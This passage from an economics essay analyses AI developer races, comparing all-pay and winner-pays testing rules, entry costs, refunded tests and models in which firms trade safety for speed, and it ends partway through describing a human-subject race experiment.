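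Lagerlöf attributes the difference to the smaller prize. A developer that has pledged $333 million is competing for the remaining $667 million, so it has less reason to try to win. When all developers are alike, total winner-pays spending equals total all-pay spending multiplied by the share of the prize left after the pledge. With two developers, that is two thirds of $500 million, or about $333 million. With ten, each pledges $474 million, which leaves 53 percent of the prize, so the total is 53 percent of $900 million, or about $474 million.

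More competition lowers each developer's bid under the all-pay rule but raises it under the winner-pays rule. When the number of developers rises from two to ten, each one's all-pay budget falls from $250 million to $90 million, because the money is more likely to be lost. Each one's winner-pays pledge rises from $333 million to $474 million. Shunda notes that contestants can respond to competition more aggressively when losing costs them nothing. Developers also make more profit under the winner-pays rule. With ten developers, each expects to make $53 million, compared with $10 million under the all-pay rule.

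The all-pay rule still costs more in this example when the prizes are unequal. With prizes of $1,000 million and $600 million, the stronger developer pledges about $298 million and the weaker one $219 million under the winner-pays rule. Total spending averages $264 million, compared with $375 million under the all-pay rule.

The gap depends on how strongly money improves the odds. In Tullock's general formula, which raises bids to a power r before comparing them, Shunda finds that each of n equal contestants pledges V(n − 1)r/((n − 1)r + n). For two developers at a power of 2, the winner pays $500 million, while the all-pay total is already the whole $1,000 million prize. The gap is therefore $500 million, up from $167 million in the lottery. At a power of 10, the winner-pays total is $833 million, and as the power rises further, it approaches $1,000 million and the gap shrinks toward zero.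 The choice of rule therefore matters most in races where money improves the odds steeply but doesn't guarantee victory.

These results assume that each developer cares only about its own profit. Shunda also considers players who copy whoever is doing better than the others, which favours bids that hurt rivals. In the lottery, each pledge then settles at half the prize, however many players there are. For two developers, that means $500 million each instead of $333 million. Pledges never exceed the prize, because a player that pledged more would lose money by winning, and more cautious players would do better. The all-pay rule has no such limit. Shunda cites earlier work by Hehenkamp and colleagues in which the same copying leads players to spend more in total than the prize when r is above 1.

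### Paying some now and some later

Lagerlöf's main model is a hybrid contest in which each contestant chooses how much to spend beforehand and how much to pledge to spend if it wins. In one of Lagerlöf's examples, companies competing for a government contract put time into their proposals and also promise expensive customer service if they win. A formula combines the two amounts into a score, and the contestants' scores determine their chances of winning.

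Suppose the race is a lottery with scores in place of bids. Each developer's score is the square root of the amount it spends beforehand multiplied by the amount it pledges to spend if it wins, so it needs some of each. With two developers and a prize of $1,000 million, each spends $100 million beforehand and pledges $200 million. Total spending is $400 million, between the winner-pays total of $333 million and the all-pay total of $500 million. The loser spends $100 million, compared with $250 million under the all-pay rule.

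With ten developers, each spends $31 million beforehand but pledges $310 million. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects to pay ten cents for each dollar it pledges, so pledges have become the cheaper way to compete. Total spending rises to $621 million, of which the nine losers pay $279 million. In a pure all-pay lottery, the losers would pay $810 million.

Lagerlöf proves that when all contestants are alike and the race is noisy, a hybrid contest always has lower total spending than the corresponding all-pay contest, again because any pledge makes the prize smaller. Adding contestants can even reduce total spending if it is easy enough to replace spending with pledges. In one of Lagerlöf's examples, total spending peaks at about 82 percent of the prize with 11 contestants and falls to 77 percent with 30. An AI race is unlikely to have that many serious contenders, so the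 smaller losses for losing developers seem more relevant than this decline.

### When each extra test costs more

So far, a dollar bid has cost a developer a dollar. In practice, a developer that wants to test faster may have to hire less experienced staff or take computing power away from better uses, so each extra unit of testing costs more than the last. Vartiainen models this by setting a bidder's cost to the square of its bid. With two equal bidders and a prize of 1, the bids total 4/3 on average under the all-pay rule and 1 under the winner-pays rule. As the number of bidders grows, the all-pay total approaches 2 while the winner-pays total stays at 1.

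These figures measure how much testing the bidders deliver, not what it costs them. In an invented example with the same squared pattern, 100 units of testing cost a developer $1,000 million and 50 units cost $250 million. Under the winner-pays rule, both developers pledge 100 units, and the winner does the testing for $1,000 million. Under the all-pay rule, each does 67 units on average, for a total of 133, at an average cost of $500 million each. Total spending is the same under both rules, but the all-pay rule produces a third more testing because two moderate programmes cost less per unit than one very large one.

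Much of the extra testing under the all-pay rule is on the losing system. The winner does 80 units on average and the loser does 53. Under the winner-pays rule, the winner does 100 units if it completes the testing it promised before launch. So even if testing always made a system safer, the all-pay rule would put a less tested system on the market, despite producing more testing in total. It might still be the better rule, depending on how much anyone could learn from the loser's 53 units.

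### Experiments with both rules

Laboratory experiments have mostly compared the two rules in decisive auctions where each bidder knows only its own value for the prize. Revenue equivalence implies that bidders should then pay the same total under both rules. *A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information* (Barut, Kovenock and Noussair, 2002) reports 23 sessions with several identical prizes in each auction. Bidders paid about the same total under both rules, and more than they would in equilibrium. The prizes were more likely to go to the bidders who valued them most when only the winners paid.

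A race to be first has only one main prize, and the number of prizes may affect how much people overspend. In experiments from a 1999 working paper of the same title, six bidders competed for either two or four prizes. Under the all-pay rule, they paid more when there were two prizes than when there were four, although the equilibrium totals are the same. *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* (Noussair and Silver, 2006) tested the all-pay rule with a single prize. Its bidders paid significantly more than in equilibrium, and also more than bidders in a similar study of the winner-pays rule, though their bids moved closer to equilibrium as they gained experience. Comparing these two separate studies suggests that people competing for one prize overspend more under the all-pay rule than under the winner-pays rule.

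*Bidding to Give* (Schram and Onderstal, 2009) compared a winner-pays auction, an all-pay auction and a lottery for raising money for charity. The all-pay auction raised substantially more than either of the others. Theory also predicts a difference here, because people who care about a charity benefit from money that others give. Outbidding someone in a winner-pays auction cancels their payment to the charity, whereas in an all-pay auction they still pay. A testing race would be partly similar if developers published their results and learned from each other's tests. Each developer would then benefit from its rivals' spending, and under the winner-pays rule it would lose that benefit by outbidding them.

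Bidders may also care what others infer from their spending. *Signalling in auctions* (Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 336 participants. In each round, three people bid for a prize that each valued at between 1 and 100 points, and a fourth, the observer, guessed each bidder's value. In the main version, every bidder received half of the observer's guess about them as a bonus, whether or not they won. Without the bonus, the three bidders should pay a total of 50 points in equilibrium under either rule. With the bonus, and with the observer told only who had won, they should pay about 72.

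When the observer also sees the payments, the rules should raise different amounts. In equilibrium, bidders pay a total of 125 points under the all-pay rule, 75 in a winner-pays auction where the winner pays its own bid, and 87.5 in one where it pays the second-highest bid. Under the all-pay rule, even a losing bidder can impress the observer by paying a lot. Bos and colleagues found that the all-pay auction with visible payments did raise the most money, though it was less likely than the winner-pays auctions to give the prize to the person who valued it most. Participants in the winner-pays auctions bid below equilibrium. If investors treat a large testing budget as a sign of strength, publishing those budgets could increase spending under the all-pay rule, even by developers that expect to lose.

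None of these experiments included a winner-pays race in which the highest bidder could lose. Shunda knew of no such experiment in 2010 and expected people to bid above equilibrium in one, as they usually do in all-pay contests. If they do, the winner-pays rule may save less in a noisy race than the formulas imply.

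## When the test has a fixed price

In the races above, each developer sets its own budget. If a test instead has a pass mark and a fixed price, c, a developer that spends less than c fails, and spending more than c brings no further benefit. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* proves that if a regulator simply admits every system that meets the standard, each developer either spends exactly c or stays out.

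Economists call such an expense an entry cost. *Second Price Auctions with Private Entry Costs* defines it as a cost that a bidder bears whether or not it wins, that doesn't depend on the size of its bid, and that brings the seller no income. An entry fee, by contrast, is paid to the seller, as Ke, Kubitz and Liu (2026) point out in *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry*. A developer deciding whether to enter treats the two alike, but for society the fee is a transfer, while the entry cost uses up resources.

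Suppose every developer that takes the test passes, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize V. If k developers enter, each has a 1/k chance of winning, so its expected winnings are V/k, before subtracting the price of the test. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) note in *Tournaments with a Standard* that giving an indivisible prize to a random contestant who passes can stand in for sharing it equally among all who pass. The model therefore also fits a market that the successful developers divide evenly, as long as they care only about expected profit.

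### How many developers enter

Under the all-pay rule, another developer gains by entering as long as its share of the prize, V/k, covers the price of the test. With a $1,000 million prize and a $100 million test, the tenth entrant breaks even and an eleventh would lose $9 million on average. The ten tests together cost as much as the prize is worth, as in Posner's example of ten equal firms. McAfee and McMillan, in *Auctions with entry*, use the same stopping rule and credit French and McCormick (1984) with the result that the winner's expected profit from the auction equals the bidders' total entry costs.

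The number of entrants must be whole, so total spending seldom equals the prize exactly. At a price of $300 million, three developers enter and spend $900 million, while at $600 million only one enters and keeps $400 million of the $1 billion prize. But total spending always exceeds half the prize if the test is worth taking at all, because otherwise another developer could enter without pushing the total above the prize.

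This count assumes that each developer knows who else is in. If n developers decide at the same time, each may enter with some probability p, and the chance that at least one enters is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each developer is equally likely to be the eventual winner, so its own chance of winning is that figure divided by n. Dividing again by p gives its chance of winning once it has entered. Entering must break even on average, or every developer would enter or none would, which gives

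V × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np) = c.

With two developers, the left side simplifies to V(1 − p/2). For a $600 million test, p is 0.8, as in the two-strategy example near the start, and both developers stay out 4 percent of the time. Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, derive a more general condition for auctions in which the winner must also pay for the object.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by np shows that average total spending, npc, equals the prize times the chance that somebody enters. In the example, that is 96 percent of $1,000 million, or $960 million. In the next table, the price stays at $600 million and the number of potential entrants increases.

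| Potential entrants | Chance that each enters | Chance that nobody enters | Average total spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 percent | 4 percent | 960 |
| 3 | 48 percent | 14 percent | 856 |
| 5 | 26 percent | 22 percent | 776 |
| 10 | 12 percent | 28 percent | 723 |

Spending falls as the field grows, but only because more races have no entrants. Elberfeld and Wolfstetter (1996), in *A Dynamic Model of Bertrand Competition with Entry*, find the same pattern in a harsher market, where a second entrant starts a price war that wipes out both firms' profits. In their numerical example, going from two potential entrants to five lowers the value of the market to society by 24 percent. The loss shrinks to about 2 percent if firms are fairly patient and can reconsider after a round in which nobody entered. A testing race with no entrants would likewise usually mean a delay, since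 the developers could reconsider.

The more common problem is too many entrants. Suppose society also gains $1,000 million if at least one system passes, and nothing more if a second does. With two developers and the $600 million test, the average gain and the average cost are both $960 million, so the net gain is zero. If one developer entered for certain and the other stayed out, the net gain would be $400 million. If the developers must still decide independently, Levin and Smith's formula gives a best entry probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, which raises the net gain to $160 million. A government could lower the probability to 0.4 by charging an entry fee of $200 million on top of the test, but there would then be a 36 percent chance that nobody enters.

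Levin and Smith recommend an entry fee when the prize is worth the same to every bidder. When bidders' values are private and independent, they find that free entry is best, because a newcomer may value the prize more than any existing bidder does. A race among developers with similar products is closer to the first case.

Organisers can also limit entry directly. Ke and colleagues report that the 2020 sale of Virgin Australia had about 20 potential buyers, at least eight preliminary bids and a shortlist of four. In their laboratory auctions, bidders first stated their interest without commitment, and those who stated the most interest went through. The combined gains of the seller and the bidders were higher than with unrestricted entry, whether entry was cheap or expensive. A cap that picked entrants at random also improved on unrestricted entry when entry was expensive.

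### Deferred tests and refunded tests

Under the winner-pays rule, the losers may never take the test, or someone else may pay for it, as when a lawyer who is paid only for winning covers the cost of a client's lost case.

Suppose 20 developers can draw lots for the right to sell first, and only the winner takes the test. Joining the draw is free, so all 20 join, and each expects a twentieth of $900 million, or $45 million. Total spending is $100 million however many join.

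If all 20 take the test and a public fund repays the 19 that lose, each developer again expects $45 million. But the testing now uses $2,000 million worth of work and computing power, of which the fund pays $1,900 million. Under the all-pay rule, the same 20 developers would use about $1,000 million, because either ten of them would enter or, if they all decided at once, each would enter with a probability of about one half.

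The refunds attract extra entrants because the money comes from outside the race. If the winner had to repay the losers in a race with k entrants, it would keep V − kc. Each entrant's expected payoff would be (V − kc)/k = V/k − c, the same as under the all-pay rule, so entry would again stop at ten.

Even partial refunds have a large effect on entry. If losers bear a fraction s of the price, entering pays as long as the number of entrants is at most 1 + (V − c)/(sc), which is 1 + 9/s in this example. Refunding half of the losers' costs raises the maximum number of entrants from 10 to 19, and the resources used from $1,000 million to $1,900 million. In Siegel's decisive races, the same change did not affect expected profits and hardly affected total spending. Here, refunds make entry more profitable, which attracts new entrants until the extra profit is gone.

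Refunds have the advantage of guaranteeing an entrant when tests are expensive. With two developers and a $600 million test, both would enter for certain. Their tests would cost a total of $1,200 million, compared with an average of $960 million without refunds. The extra $240 million would remove a 4 percent chance that nobody enters, which is worthwhile only if a system that passes is worth more than $6,000 million to society.

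### When systems can fail

If every system is sure to pass, one test is enough. But real systems can fail, and sometimes all of them do. Drugov and colleagues mention the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars that nobody won. The best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles.

Suppose each system has an even chance of passing, independently of the others, and each test costs $100 million whether or not the system passes. Society still gains $1,000 million if at least one passes. The first entrant therefore adds an expected $500 million. A second matters only if the first fails, so it adds $250 million, and a third adds $125 million. A fourth would add $62.5 million, which is less than its test costs. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

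| Entrants | Chance that at least one passes | Value added by the last entrant | Each entrant's expected winnings | Society's gain after test costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| 2 | 75 percent | 250 | 375 | 550 |
| 3 | 87.5 percent | 125 | 292 | 575 |
| 4 | 93.8 percent | 63 | 234 | 538 |
| 9 | 99.8 percent | 2 | 111 | 98 |
| 10 | 99.9 percent | 1 | 99.9 | −1 |

Society does best with three entrants, but nine enter under the all-pay rule because the ninth still expects to win $111 million. The second and third tests provide insurance against failure. The other six cost $600 million but add only $123 million worth of insurance, so $477 million is wasted.

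The ninth developer wins most of its $111 million at the expense of the other eight. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the same gap in patent races, where a firm values the whole patent but society values only getting the discovery sooner than someone else would have made it. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this business stealing. In their model of an ordinary market, where each firm must pay a set-up cost, seven firms enter in a case where three would be best, and 26 enter in a case where eight would be best.

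Mankiw and Whinston also explain why too few firms might enter. A firm doesn't capture everything its customers gain, and customers may value variety. In a testing race, society could gain much more from a safe system than the $1,000 million at stake for the developer. But society's gain would have to be at least $51,200 million to justify the ninth entrant's $100 million test. The variety argument is stronger if developers that come second can still sell their systems and those systems differ in useful ways.

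The insurance is worth more when systems fail for different reasons. If they all share one flaw, they pass or fail together, and a second test adds no protection. The best number of entrants is then one, but five still enter, each expecting to win a fifth of $500 million. Developers that use similar training methods and data probably fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent failures, so the example with independent failures may overstate how many tests are worth having.

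Society could also buy the insurance more cheaply by testing one system at a time and stopping at the first pass. That takes two tests on average, at a cost of $200 million, but may require several rounds. If society can keep drawing on new systems, one test at a time is best as long as each round of delay costs less than $100 million. Two at once are best when a round costs between $100 million and $400 million, and three above that, up to $1,100 million. Bolton and Farrell (1990) argue in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* that firms left to coordinate by themselves will produce delay, duplication or both. They think decentralisation is still worthwhile when there is little urgency or when firms know a lot that a planner doesn't, but not when the matter is urgent and private knowledge matters less. A regulator that knew which systems were likely to pass could therefore help most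 when testing is urgent.

A developer that fails may also be able to try again. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models contestants who pay for each attempt and stop when they are satisfied with a result. The best result wins. Suppose the prize is $1,000 million and each attempt costs $100 million. With two contestants, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top fifth, which takes five attempts on average. With five contestants, each stops at a result in the top half, which takes two. Both races average ten attempts in total, which cost as much as the prize, but the smaller race produces better results. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that two contestants are best if attempts are unlimited. Larger fields can be better when each contestant has only a few attempts and a rare result may be far better than the rest. They compare this case to the dozens of COVID-19 vaccines that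 the American government funded in parallel.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that when attempts are limited and cheap, an extra rival can make contestants in a research tournament hold out for better results. This corrects Taylor's (1995) argument for small fields in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, which held that free entry is a mistake because each contestant tries less hard as the field grows. The effect of an extra rival matters less with a pass mark, because the winner needs only a system that passes.

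### Where the savings go

Deferring the test cut total spending from $1,000 million to $100 million in the example with 20 developers, but only because a random draw decided who won. If developers can influence who comes first, for instance by hiring more engineers to finish the system sooner, they will still spend money competing for the prize. As long as they break even on average, their total spending equals the prize times the chance that somebody wins it, so whatever they save on tests must go into other spending on the race.

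To see how much, suppose the 20 developers compete in Tullock's lottery, where money spent on speed buys tickets. They learn how many have entered before they set their speed budgets, and they don't get that money back. Every system passes the test, which again costs $100 million. The table gives spending in millions of dollars.

| Who pays for the test | Entrants | Spending on tests | Spending on speed | Total |
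|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entrant | 3 | 300 | 667 | 967 |
| Only the winner, after winning | 20 | 100 | 855 | 955 |
| Only the winner, with losers refunded | 20 | 2,000 | 855 | 2,855 |

When every entrant pays for a test, only three developers enter, because a fourth would expect to earn $62.5 million from the speed race and pay $100 million for its test. Deferring the test saves $200 million on testing. But without that upfront cost, the other 17 developers also enter, and spending on speed rises by $188 million, so total spending falls by only $12 million. With refunds, developers race just as hard on speed and also run 20 tests.

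Cheaper tests have a similar effect. If the price fell from $100 million to $25 million and every entrant still had to pay it, six developers would enter instead of three. Spending on tests would halve to $150 million, spending on speed would rise from $667 million to $833 million, and the total would go up slightly.

The saving is more likely to last if few companies can compete. With only two capable developers, total spending is $700 million if both pay for a test and $550 million if only the winner pays, after the race. Deferral saves the price of one test and $50 million in spending on speed, because the prize is worth less to a winner that must still pay for a test. How much a cheaper or deferred test saves therefore depends on how many other developers could enter the race.

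A safety rule can also fail to reduce the reward for speed. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the companies because each still gains as much from arriving earlier. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4 percent.

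These percentages describe a hypothetical scenario, because Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example and chooses the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. Safety effort is also fixed in the model, so companies cannot move money from tests to speed as they do in the table. The comparison still supports the narrower point that making companies do more safety work need not make them less eager to be first.

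## When developers race by testing for less time

In the models so far, a developer that wanted to be first had to spend more. It can also finish sooner by testing less, which saves money and time. A pass mark limits how much testing it can cut, but the developer can still skip any test the pass mark doesn't require and rush the ones it runs itself.

In an invented example, a full testing programme takes 20 weeks and costs $100 million, and a developer can halve both. Two developers start at the same time, and the first to finish gets a $1,000 million prize. If both test fully, each expects to make $400 million. If only one halves its programme, it is sure to win and makes $950 million. If both halve their programmes, each expects to make $450 million, while one that went back to full testing would lose the race and the $100 million it spent on tests. Each developer does better by halving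 its programme whatever its rival does, so both cut their tests.

Total spending falls from $200 million to $100 million, and the dissipation rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. But suppose a serious fault in the winning system would cost the public $5,000 million, and the chance that testing misses one rises from 2 to 6 percent. The expected harm then grows by $200 million, twice what the developers save, and no measure of spending includes it. The winner-pays rule doesn't help, because if only one developer cuts its testing, it still makes $950 million and its rival makes nothing.

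### Paying at the start or by the month

Economists first studied races against time to understand patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each firm pays a lump sum at the start. A larger sum gives the firm a better chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first to make it gets the patent. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that each firm pays a running cost until one of them wins.

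The lump sum is a pure all-pay cost. Loury's race is the same as Tullock's lottery in the simplest version, where speed is proportional to the sum paid and delay doesn't reduce the prize's value. Two developers pay $250 million each.

The running cost is harder to classify as all-pay or winner-pays. A losing developer pays for every month until its rival wins and gets none of that money back, so the sunk fraction is 1 here too. But a fast rival ends the race early and saves everyone the cost of the remaining months. Let x be what a developer would expect to pay if it worked alone, and suppose that going twice as fast doubles x, as it does with the lump sum. The developer's average bill in a race is then x multiplied by its chance of winning. A developer that pledged x and paid only if it won would have the same average bill, so both developers have the same reasons to hurry.

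The table compares the three arrangements for a prize of $1,000 million. "Pace" is what a developer would expect to pay if it worked alone at the speed it chooses in the race. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Developers | How costs fall | Each developer's pace | Total spending | Losers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lump sum at the start | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | Running cost until someone wins | 333 | 333 | 167 |
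| 2 | Only the winner pays | 333 | 333 | 0 |
| 10 | Lump sum at the start | 90 | 900 | 810 |
| 10 | Running cost until someone wins | 474 | 474 | 426 |
| 10 | Only the winner pays | 474 | 474 | 0 |

A running cost makes developers behave as they would under the winner-pays rule, although the losers still pay. Each developer speeds up when more rivals join, whereas with a lump-sum cost it slows down. A developer that pays its testers and rents its computers by the month may therefore hurry more than one that bought everything in advance. If it hurries by skipping tests, the race with lower spending could also be more dangerous.

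### When safety costs speed

Models of AI races mostly treat safety as something that slows a developer down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models, which leaves out money. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing.

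A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity plays the same role as the prize V, because it is how much more a team values winning than seeing a rival win.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

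When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore stays behind as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 has only a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

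The next table applies the formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

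More teams, more enmity and more information each make the race more dangerous in these examples. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks.

Every team in this model gives up speed for safety before it knows whether it will win, much as bidders in an all-pay auction pay whether or not they win. Nobody can refund the lost speed, but a smaller prize would reduce the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of its profits if it wins. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms value each donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster with two fully informed teams falls from 42 to 28 percent.

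*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safety costs money and slows firms down. In each round, a careful firm pays c and advances one step, while a careless firm pays nothing and advances s steps, with s greater than 1. The firms also share some income in every round, and the first to reach the goal gets a large prize. A careless firm has a probability p of losing everything. A careful firm pays c until the race ends, whether or not it wins, so c is a running cost like Lee and Wilde's.

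Two careless firms reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. When the prize is large, both do better if both are careful, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever firm is more successful. Carefulness then becomes the more common choice only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless firm takes the whole prize when it races a careful one. If careless firms move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between these thresholds, all the firms would gain if they were all careful, but they are mostly careless.

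The testing bill, c, appears in neither threshold. When the prize is large enough, refunding the bill would barely change firms' reasons to cut corners, because they are competing for the prize and careful work is slow. Han and colleagues instead look at firms that give up some of their own speed to slow a careless rival or speed up a careful one. Slowing rivals can do harm when the risk is low and fast development is better for everyone, but helping careful firms doesn't have this drawback.

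### When a disaster would hit every developer

In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the firm whose carelessness caused it. A disaster with a very powerful AI system could also ruin the developer's rivals, and that possibility changes what a developer gains by testing for longer.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each devotes a larger share to speed. This shift raises the chance of catastrophe, and it could happen without any increase in total spending.

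When enough firms compete, they keep racing even if building AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are too few firms for them to race at an expected loss, the extra resources also make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that threshold, they make the race more dangerous. Public money for testing could therefore increase the danger in a race among many firms if developers can move their own money from tests to speed.

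Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even a very large shared catastrophe may not deter anyone. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and whoever launches first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each developer D. A developer expects 0.9 × $1,000 million − 0.1 × D if it launches first, and −0.1 × D if it waits. Launching first is better by $900 million, however large D is.

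The argument depends on the rival launching anyway and being just as dangerous. If a developer can lower the overall risk by waiting, D no longer cancels out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this case with two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily whatever they do. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. Neither development nor safety costs the firms any money, so a firm that waits gives up only the extra profit it could have made by moving faster.

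The firms race when the danger is small and keep pace with safety research when it is large. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both move at the speed of safety research. If the chance of disaster during a race is a constant 5 percent a year, the firms are equally well off either way. If the chance is higher, both would be better off moving at the speed of safety research, but they may still race because neither wants to slow down alone.

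Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. But Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information only to judge how much to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the threat of a response helps hold the rival back.

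### How much the prize adds to the danger

Gan tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. In the model, three companies move from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they race, and 69 months when a common rule makes every company devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, with that share chosen to maximise their joint profits.

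The companies race for two reasons. They are in a contest, where arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company also counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, because the rest falls on its two rivals. The table shows what happens when one or both of these reasons are removed.

| Case | Months | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
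|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 55 | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 37 | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| Common rule | 69 | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

Every company in the table devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. The 4 percent chance of catastrophe quoted above for a common rule assumes they devote 25 percent.

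The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. If the companies first start to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A company that counts a third of the danger acts as though every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

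The 18 months and the 75 percent are both scenario inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. That averages to 44 percent, so shared danger explains more than half. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. If they would need less than about 13 months, no contest is strong enough to make them do so.

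The number of companies also has a large effect. With two companies, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each uses all the computing power not used for safety, and the chance is 81 percent. A single company slowing down has fairly little effect. If one of three companies slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

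### When developers wait for each other

Competition can also make developers too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each launch an AI system now or test it for a period first. A launch shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing gives only an imperfect signal. A firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market, but if its system does harm, it pays for part of the damage.

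Developers build their systems in similar ways, so the systems may share flaws. If two systems share all their flaws and testing is imprecise, each firm would like the other to launch first. The launch acts as an all-pay test with a public result. The firm that launches bears the liability, while its rival learns for free whether its own system is safe. One or both firms may therefore hold back, even though launching together would earn them more in total.

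If testing is perfect, a launch reveals nothing that a test wouldn't. The firms would then earn more in total if both tested first, but each may launch early to gain market share. An early launch is more likely when the firms' systems are similar, because it takes customers from a rival only if the rival's system is also safe enough to sell. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time when their flaws are independent and 80 percent of the time when they share all their flaws.

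As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early to launching too rarely. When the risk is high enough, neither firm launches before testing, which also maximises their joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that more precise tests can make a rush to launch more or less likely, depending on how precise the tests already are.

Even a firm with no rival may launch at the wrong time, because it ignores both the harm it doesn't pay for and the benefits its customers keep. If it pays a quarter of any damage, others bear three times as much as it does. Choi and colleagues show that its timing is then right for society only if customers gain three times as much as the firm earns. In a race, correct liability doesn't ensure the right timing, because each firm still wants to take its rival's customers.

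### Races played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race based on the model of Han and colleagues. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the race in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

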